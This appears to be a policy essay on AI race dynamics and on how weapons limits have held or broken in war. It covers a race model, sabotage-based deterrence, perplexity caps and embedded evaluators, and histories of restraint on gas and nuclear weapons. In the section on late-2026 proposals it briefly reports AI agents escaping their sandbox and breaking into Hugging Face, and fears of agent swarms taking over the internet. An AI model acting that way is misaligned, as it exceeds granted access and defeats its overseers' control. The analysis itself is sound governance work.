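1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down.
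3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and only its AI matters.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster that ruins everyone.
5. A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whether it or a rival wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with willingness to take risks.

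If every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*, the leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and would then score about *s* − *Δ*. If the second team stays behind, it scores (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no more than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *Δ*/*e*, or to 1 if *Δ*/*e* is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%.

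More teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the leading team's advantage. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), where *μ* is the largest possible gap, so it is a third of the maximum with two teams and a sixth with five.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), capped at 1. Extra teams are still harmful, but for a different reason. A team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, and with many rivals it probably won't, so it has less to lose by cutting safety.

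The table gives the average chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

When teams know how close the race is, the average danger rises because they cut safety sharply in close races. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but with two teams and an enmity of 1, the lead is large enough for this knowledge to reduce the danger in only one race in four.

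In this model, war would probably increase the chance of disaster by raising enmity. When two teams know each other's capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases that chance from 42% to 67%, even though neither team has learned anything new about the technology.

The model leaves out much that matters in practice. Teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other later. They all judge the danger correctly, whereas real companies disagree about it. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, but a real company may lose time by releasing a model that fails. Most importantly, teams cannot make an agreement, inspect each other or sabotage each other. The finding about knowledge therefore does not show that inspections are harmful, because inspectors could enforce a limit that changes how the teams behave.

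### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is the former Google chief whose venture makes the Bumblebee drone, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country about to gain sole control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would threaten every other country's survival, so its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

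*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A country could respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance by spying, then covertly sabotaging a training run, then launching open cyberattacks, and finally bombing the data centres. If every country expected this response, none would try to gain dominance. The paper recommends that governments make the deterrence more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. It also opposes a secret American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, because China would notice it and respond.

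Their argument is attractive because it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. It also starts from the sound observation that a huge data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage.

Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage of AI would have to come before the feared event, based on a guess about a rival's progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments could not see that progress clearly or set it back for long.

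A country might also attack too early out of fear, or too late because the decisive advance was in software. Engineers can copy a finished model to another site before anyone bombs the first. Israel's air strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 is a discouraging precedent, since Iraq then secretly started a larger nuclear weapons programme.

Nuclear deterrence worked despite vague red lines and poor information, as defenders can point out, but it came close to failing several times, and governments had years to learn from each crisis. They may not have that much time with AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors.

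### The proposals of late 2026

Companies began to ask for shared limits after some of their systems got out of control. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

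Governments responded with mild measures. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promise a further exchange of views in or by November. Neither statement limits what either country may build. The channel could still help during an accident, when each side might otherwise suspect an attack.

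Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, four days after the agreement with China, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is not legally binding, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

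OpenAI and Anthropic each went further on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

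Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten each time, its perplexity is 10, and if that improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Developers can calculate perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Under a limit, they could not go below a certain perplexity until they had the required safeguards.

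Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's record on a closely related measure and offered to collaborate on shared ones. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies also improve models after pretraining through reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for solving problems. A limit on perplexity would not restrict that stage and would push companies to do more of it.

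Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. Ivanov compared models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (range 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take almost two under a strict limit. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, partly because companies facing a limit would work harder on everything the limit didn't cover.

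Amodei's essay proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace development generally. He also announced two voluntary steps. After training each model that advanced the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It would also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

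In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström considers the waiting period hopelessly short. If six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, as he supposes, the waiting periods add up to 84 days. Amodei called the measure a first small step, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow.

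Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, makes a broader objection on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. It therefore argues that the United States should pause immediately to show that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, the group thinks the United States should resume development, but only as fast as it must to stay ahead.

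Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He may be right that one country cannot pause for long by itself, but this is a weak objection to Lifland's plan, which includes resuming development if the talks fail. The plan's main weakness is that China might use the talks to catch up, which would not take long if the American lead is short.

Still, both companies have accepted some delays without waiting for an agreement. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the company says this came "at a real competitive cost". The race model can explain such restraint, since leading teams have more room for safety than close followers. If that explanation is right, the delays would shrink if a rival caught up.

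### When security pressure slows research

National security can also be a reason to slow AI research. In early December 2026, Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* described a request from the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government. The companies' AI had found weaknesses in cryptography, which protects bank payments and military messages. The agency wanted the companies to pause this research and confine further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

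The companies did not announce a pause. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The request resembles that of the fission committee of 1940, when the approach of war persuaded American physicists to stop publishing. In both cases, people feared that an enemy would learn something useful. Such fear restrains publication more than the work itself, and a small team coordinating with a codebreaking agency might well develop the attacks. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research,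 because defenders need time to replace weak codes.

### What a war would change

In wartime, an AI company might no longer get to decide whether to keep its safety commitments. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. The government could clearly use the act to get priority for an AI service that a company already sells. It is less clear that it could make a company retrain a model without its safeguards, because the retrained model would be a different product. Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic before the war with Iran began, so a government in greater danger would presumably be more willing to try.

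Secrecy would make the frameworks harder to apply. OpenAI's framework lets it relax safeguards in response to a competitor only if it publicly acknowledges the change, which it might be unable to do if the work were classified. Outside evaluators might need security clearances to keep their access, and could then lose the right to publish. During the Manhattan Project, secrecy kept independent scientists from checking whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

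GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, but those laws would not fill this gap. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so many of the models that a government would want most urgently could fall outside it.

### Which remedies companies and governments have tried

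A safety rule constrains a company in an emergency only if it is hard to change during one. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Lawmakers could instead require several months' notice before a company weakens a safeguard, which would prevent it from doing so within days of a competitor's launch. However, a company might then weaken its framework in advance to keep its options open, just as the land mine treaty's notice period encouraged frightened members to leave early.

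Expiry dates on waivers would help restore limits after an emergency, though governments have had mixed results with them. Most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so dozens of times since 1950. An American national emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it, yet presidents kept the one declared over Iran in 1979 going for more than four decades. An expiry date does at least force someone to take responsibility for each extension. It would work better if a different body had to approve the renewal and see evidence that the threat remained. Neither OpenAI's competitor clause nor the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons sets a date for restoring a relaxed safeguard.

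Verification between rivals has barely begun. OpenAI and Anthropic have published useful records of their pretraining, but each company measured itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that publication gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. According to the race model, publication could therefore increase the danger unless it leads to an enforceable limit. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a company was within the limit, not how close it was.

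Inspectors verifying an agreement between the United States and China could start by counting advanced chips and measuring data centres' electricity use. These checks would detect a huge training run more easily than an improvement in software. The two governments have so far agreed only to talk and to report incidents. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would take the first risk.

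Companies have tried embedded evaluators more fully than any other remedy. These outsiders work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank examiners do. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

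The evaluators can check things that no published framework reveals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they monitor how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A sudden change in any of these could warn outsiders that a company was giving up caution for speed, even before it changed its policy. But the evaluators are there at the companies' invitation, which a company could withdraw under pressure. Amodei wants a law to require them at every leading developer. To keep them working through a war, the law would also have to give some of them security clearances in advance and name an official outside the military chain of command to whom they could report.

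## What research says about when limits survive

Putting evaluators inside AI companies makes the most sense if limits fail because nobody can check them. Scholars who study past wars have offered at least four other explanations for why some limits survive and others don't. Each fits some of the history well and the rest poorly.

| What keeps a limit in place | A limit should survive when | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
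|---|---|---|---|
| Low military usefulness | Other weapons do the job as well | Britain's rejection of gas bombing in 1944 | No American gas attacks on Japanese-held caves in 1945 |
| Fear of retaliation | The enemy can reply in kind | No gas warfare between Britain and Germany after 1939 | No American nuclear attack in Vietnam |
| Moral stigma | People think the weapon is wrong in itself | No American nuclear attack on Iraq in 1991 | Submarine attacks on merchant ships, which governments had also condemned |
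| Organisational habit | The weapon does not suit the way a service plans to fight | Little interest in gas among British and German generals | The American submarine campaign of 1941–45 |
| Ease of verification | Each side can see whether the other complies | Destruction of declared gas stocks under inspection | The Geneva Protocol, which had no inspectors |

### Three weapons in one war

Between the world wars, governments condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of civilians, and gas. In 1939 they wanted limits on all three, although they thought all three were militarily important. The limit on submarines broke soon after the fighting began and the limit on bombing broke later, but the limit on gas held. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) uses this difference to test competing explanations. Britain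 and Germany had all three weapons in the same war, so the general ferocity of the war cannot explain why only one limit held.

Legro concentrates on accidents, because a limit can break even when both governments want to keep it. A submarine captain may mistake a liner for a warship, or a bomber crew may get lost over a city. He asks why some of these incidents led to open escalation while governments let others pass, and compares four answers:

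- **Friction.** The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used this word for the confusion of war. On this view accidents are random, and escalation is most likely where operations are complex and information is poor.
- **The security dilemma.** Each side's precautions frighten the other. Escalation is most likely when striking first brings a large advantage, because each side then fears waiting.
- **Standard organisation theory.** All armed forces want freedom of action and prefer to attack, so they should press for escalation with every weapon.
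- **Military culture.** Services hold different beliefs about how to win. They press for escalation only with weapons that suit those beliefs.

The cultural explanation also predicts how a service will behave after an accident. A service that wants to use the weapon will blame the enemy, publicise the incident and stress the advantages of escalating. If the weapon does not fit its plans, it will play the incident down, accept that it was an accident and reassure the enemy.

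Legro finds that military culture best fits the pattern. Germany's submarine officers had prepared to attack merchant ships, while British admirals saw submarines mainly as weapons against warships and were slower to abandon the rules. The positions were reversed for bombing, because the Royal Air Force had built its identity around bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had planned mostly to support the army. Neither army had much use for gas, which slowed movement and complicated supply.

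The effect of culture is hard to separate from fear of retaliation, however. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas, and the gas killed dozens of people. Allied commanders kept the cause quiet. Legro would expect this of services that did not want a gas war, but commanders who wanted one and feared that Germany would strike first would have done the same.

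A more serious objection is that military habits have their own causes. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, accept that armies were badly prepared for gas warfare in 1939, but argue that legal and moral opposition was a large part of the reason. An officer had little to gain from planning around a weapon his government had promised not to use first. If they are right, Legro has described how the stigma worked rather than found an alternative explanation. Legro does give the treaty some weight, so the dispute is partly about which cause mattered more.

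The American submarine campaign is a harder case for Legro because he based his explanation on a comparison of Britain and Germany. The US Navy had trained its submarines mainly to fight warships, so its culture should have favoured restraint. Yet its senior planners spent 1941 preparing for unrestricted submarine warfare. Legro could reply that the planners changed the culture first, but if a few admirals can do that within a year because they expect a war, culture offers little protection against an acute threat.

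### How gas acquired its stigma

The political scientist Richard Price puts more weight on moral stigma. He and Nina Tannenwald point out that fear of retaliation cannot explain why armies did not use lethal gas against enemies who had none. Their examples include the Korean War, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Restraint was less complete in Vietnam, where American forces used tear gas and defoliants but maintained that this was not chemical warfare.

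They also ask why retaliation with gas should frighten a government more than retaliation with firebombs. Gas attacks are unusually easy to defend against, and incendiary raids killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in the Second World War. Something had already marked gas out as different, and they argue that this was largely luck:

1. Delegates accepted the 1899 ban on gas shells mainly because they thought it unimportant, since no such shells existed.
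2. After the First World War, chemical companies that wanted tariffs and army gas departments that wanted to survive spread exaggerated stories about future gas attacks. Opponents of gas repeated the stories, and the public demanded a ban.
3. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban. A committee of experts had unanimously advised limiting gas only as much as high explosives.
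4. Delegates agreed because they believed they were repeating earlier promises. The treaty never came into force, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

States banned gas even though military experts never agreed that it was useless and the experts in Washington opposed a special ban. This makes it hard to believe that states ban only useless weapons.

The excuses people gave for gas changed over time, which Price and Tannenwald take as a sign that the stigma against it grew stronger. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was no crueller than shells. David Reed, an American senator, later opposed the Geneva Protocol, arguing that blinding an enemy for an hour was kinder than bayoneting him. Until the last year of its war with Iran in the 1980s, Iraq instead denied using gas. It then said it supported the general rule against gas but had a right to defend its territory.

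Iraq's statement reads like an open declaration that survival overrides the wrong of using gas. It shows that the stigma had changed what a government could say, but had not protected the Iranian soldiers. The same problem affects a later argument by Price (2013), who wrote in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus had strengthened the taboo, because it caused an outcry and both sides in Syria denied using gas. The denials suggest that the stigma was alive, but inspectors later blamed the Syrian air force for further attacks, so a government may hide a breach instead of avoiding it.

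The stigma has also protected some people better than others. The 1899 declaration applied only between its members, which considered themselves the civilised states. Italy defended its use of gas against Ethiopia by saying that Ethiopia did not deserve to be counted among them. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told a European audience that they were living "on a civilized continent", as if a different rule applied elsewhere. The victims in both wars also could not retaliate on the same scale, so the lack of a threat of retaliation explains these cases equally well.

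In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) finds that a limit can survive for accidental reasons and become stronger afterwards. He describes a 1990 Senate hearing at which a speaker argued that gas must be abhorrent because even Hitler had not used it. Nobody present knew why Hitler had held back, but the fact that he had was enough to support the argument.

### Nuclear weapons without the fear of a reply

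Deterrence is the usual explanation for why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. It works well for the United States and the Soviet Union after the late 1950s, when each could destroy the other. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) looks for another cause in four wars where the United States had no need to fear nuclear retaliation: against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam, and against Iraq in 1991.

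She reads what officials said when they discussed the bomb. If only material factors mattered, they should have talked about targets, the number of bombs available and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo mattered, they should also have mentioned it. They might have treated it as a cost, because other people would be outraged, or said that using the bomb was wrong whatever the consequences.

In 1945 almost none of the officials who decided whether to use the atomic bomb objected to it, and the few who had doubts had to justify them. Five years later the burden of proof had begun to shift toward those who wanted to use it. When Chinese troops attacked in Korea in late 1950 and the American-led force faced possible defeat, the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave practical reasons against using atomic weapons. They had few bombs and wanted them for Europe, they saw few good targets, and they thought a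 disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere.

Officials also worried about how the world would react. A State Department officer warned that people abroad saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that using it would hurt the United States even if it did no more damage than ordinary bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, who took over command in Korea in 1951, later called nuclear attack the "ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or when the homeland's survival was at stake. Yet during the war he had authority to use atomic weapons if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

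Some of the practical reasons for not using nuclear weapons look weak. American advisers considered destroying a large dam on the Yalu River, and the head of the air force dropped the biggest conventional bomb available on it, which barely scarred the surface. He reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy the dam, so they had a clear advantage against at least one target.

Korea is good evidence that officials considered more than military results, but weaker evidence that they felt bound by a taboo. Many of them worried about losing allies, and a leader with no moral objection to using nuclear weapons might worry about that too. Tannenwald counts this as an indirect effect of the taboo, through other people's beliefs. She argues that the overall pattern of non-use makes no sense without the taboo, but does not claim that it explains most cases. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use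 of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), instead describes a tradition, which rests largely on concern for reputation and which a government could break more easily than a taboo.

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald traces the taboo against using nuclear weapons to a worldwide protest movement, Cold War politics and pressure from states without them. Because the American government long resisted the taboo, her account offers some hope to campaigners against autonomous weapons, who also face opposition from the most powerful states. But the anti-nuclear movement could point to Hiroshima and to decades in which nobody used the bomb again.

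A taboo on one weapon may also make others look more acceptable. Tannenwald suggests that the horror of nuclear weapons has shielded conventional ones from criticism. Legro notes that Americans in the Pacific accepted burning Japanese soldiers alive with flamethrowers, while some thought it illegitimate to gas them. A ban on machines that choose human targets could likewise survive without sparing anyone if it led an army to shell enemy trenches more heavily.

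### When two duties collide

Iraq broke the taboo on gas when Iranian troops were attacking across its border, but the nuclear taboo may never have been tested so severely. Price and Tannenwald acknowledge the argument that the United States never considered using nuclear weapons while its vital interests were in danger. They reply that scholars should explain how the standard for justifying nuclear use rose. Leaders in the 1950s considered using the bomb for stakes far smaller than national survival, which few people would defend now.

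The law has the same gap. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. But in Tannenwald's paraphrase, it could not say whether this held "in extreme circumstances of self-defense" when a state's survival was at stake. That unresolved case is close to Walzer's supreme emergency.

Psychology may explain why a threat weakens a taboo without removing the belief behind it. People often refuse to trade certain values for money or convenience, and are ashamed even to consider it. They behave differently when two such values conflict, because then every choice breaks a duty. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, applies this research to General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas against Japanese troops. Marshall's duty not to use gas conflicted with his duty to protect his own soldiers, and Dolan argues that such a conflict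 can make a person willing to break a weapons taboo.

This fits the cases of override better than the idea that people stop caring. It also suggests that a government can weaken a limit without criticising it, by presenting each refusal to use the weapon as a decision to let soldiers die. Mykhailo Fedorov's case for robots and drones rests on saving Ukrainian soldiers' lives, which is a real duty. A limit is more likely to survive if its defenders can show another way to protect soldiers, such as terminal guidance, which partly does so in Ukraine.

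### Clear rules and few parties

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security looked at successful and failed attempts to limit weapons across history and asked what the successes had in common. By their criteria, a limit is desirable if states find the weapon horrible enough to outweigh its military value. It is feasible if states can agree clearly on what they are giving up, can tell whether others comply, and don't need too many countries to take part.

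Clarity helps to explain why limits on gas held better than limits on submarine warfare. "No gas" is a rule that a frightened soldier can understand, and a breach is obvious. The submarine rules let a captain sink the same ship in some circumstances but not in others, so each side could suspect the other of cheating and both could gradually move towards sinking everything. Limits on bombing cities broke down in a similar way, because bombers aimed at factories often hit houses.

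Scharre and Lamberth think states are unlikely to succeed in banning all military AI but might limit particular uses. By their criteria, a ban on machines that select human targets is helped by the horror many people feel at the idea, but it would be hard to verify because the same drone may work with or without a pilot. A rule that keeps AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons has better prospects. Only nine countries would need to accept it, and it is doubtful that any of them would benefit from launching faster, though inspection would still be difficult.

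The survey's breadth makes it less vulnerable to a bad choice of cases than a study of one weapon. But a criterion such as horribleness is hard to measure separately from the outcome. Price's history shows that people now find gas horrible partly because states banned it, so explaining the ban by how horrible gas seems is close to circular.

### Experiments on the American public

Survey experiments let researchers change one thing in a story and measure the effect, which historians cannot do with a real war. Researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the story, so any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the change.

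In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had Americans read a fictional news report about a laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either attack would kill about the same number of civilians. About a fifth of people preferred the nuclear attack when both had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional attack had only a 45 percent chance.

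The experiment suggests that most Americans do not treat nuclear attack as unthinkable. Many of those who opposed it mainly feared setting a precedent that others would follow, which is a form of long-term caution. Although the researchers call the aversion to nuclear weapons weak, about half of respondents still preferred the conventional attack when it was more likely to fail than succeed and failure might leave terrorists with a bomb.

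Sagan and Valentino used a hypothetical war with higher stakes in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can order a march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad.

| Attack on Mashhad | Civilians killed | Civilians killed per American soldier saved | Share preferring the attack to the march |
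|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 5 | About 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 100 | About 48% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 5 | About 67% |

Multiplying the civilian deaths by twenty lowered support by only about eight points. Changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear, with the same death toll, lowered it by about eleven. People therefore showed some aversion to nuclear weapons as such, and it reduced support more than an additional 1.9 million foreign deaths did. In both nuclear versions, nearly 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered the attack.

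Michael Horowitz tested public support for autonomous weapons in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier polls had found most Americans opposed, but had asked about the weapons without any context. His two experiments supplied that context. People became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. Officials in Washington and Kyiv now make the same two arguments.

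*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, found that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons depended heavily on whether they thought the machines made more mistakes than human operators. It found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove the opposition. If that is right, much of the public resistance could fade as the software improves. A restraint based on reliability, like Anthropic's, would then lose support sooner than one based on a moral principle.

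### What people at peace can tell us about war

Survey respondents will never have to give the order, face the victims' families or explain the decision to an ally. The survey scenario also gives them facts that no president has, such as a firm estimate that a bomb will end the war. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of what a government would do. The direction of the change is more believable, and wartime polls support it. Americans grew more willing to use poison gas against Japan as the fighting in the Pacific became bloodier.

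Officials may also be more cautious than the public. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied declassified records of war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. A game is not a war, but unlike survey respondents, the players had to argue with colleagues and watch an opponent respond.

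Surveys bear on decisions indirectly. American officials in 1950 followed foreign opinion closely and treated it as a reason for restraint. That reason disappears if leaders expect voters to forgive them for breaking a limit. The experiments suggest that American voters often would, at least at first, if breaking it saved American soldiers.

### Where the explanations lead to different policies

These disagreements matter because the explanations imply different and sometimes conflicting policies. If fear of retaliation protects a limit, a country should keep a stock of the forbidden weapon and let its enemies know. If organisational habit protects it, keeping a stock is risky because it creates officers whose careers depend on the weapon. General Porter, who ran America's gas service, was among the first to ask to use gas. If stigma protects the limit, leaving a treaty weakens it even when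 the departing state never uses the weapon, as Norway argued about land mines.

Legro advises civilian leaders to pay attention to what their armed forces believe about winning, as well as to treaties and technical safeguards. On that view, the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command matters even if Directive 3000.09 does not change. A service that promotes officers for fielding autonomous weapons will probably interpret an unclear incident differently from one that regards those weapons as a nuisance.

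Scholars also disagree about how to test cultural explanations against realism, which explains what states do mainly by power and material interest. The political scientist Michael Desch argued that cultural explanations at best supplement realism. Duffield, Farrell and colleagues (1999) object to his standard of proof in *Isms and Schisms*, an exchange of letters with him. John Duffield complains, rightly, that Desch makes cultural explanations pass hard tests and excuses realism from them. But Desch also thinks realism works best when a state's security is at stake, as it is when a wartime threat overrides caution. Habit and stigma may therefore explain a great deal about ordinary wars but much less about desperate ones.

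### Too few cases

Legro compares three weapons in two countries, for six observations in all. They are not independent, because Britain watched what Germany did and responded. With so few observations, several explanations can fit equally well. A scholar who already knows how the war ended may also describe a military service's culture in a way that fits the outcome. The best protection against this bias is to rely on manuals, exercises and budgets from before the war.

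The choice of cases creates another problem. Researchers studied gas and nuclear weapons because the limits on them held, famously and surprisingly. A study of only surviving limits can show that stigma was present each time, but it must also include stigmatised weapons that armies used anyway to show that stigma made the difference. Legro's study is stronger because it includes submarines and bombing. Tannenwald also includes Hiroshima, but no taboo existed yet, so that case cannot show whether a taboo holds when a state is desperate.

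Decisions not to use a weapon also leave few records. A general who thinks a request for poison gas is hopeless may never write it down, so the archives contain only the proposals that seemed worth making. Tannenwald could study Korea because the United States declassified many of its papers decades later. Comparable records from Moscow and Beijing are much harder to obtain, and those on the drones now used in Ukraine will probably stay closed for years.
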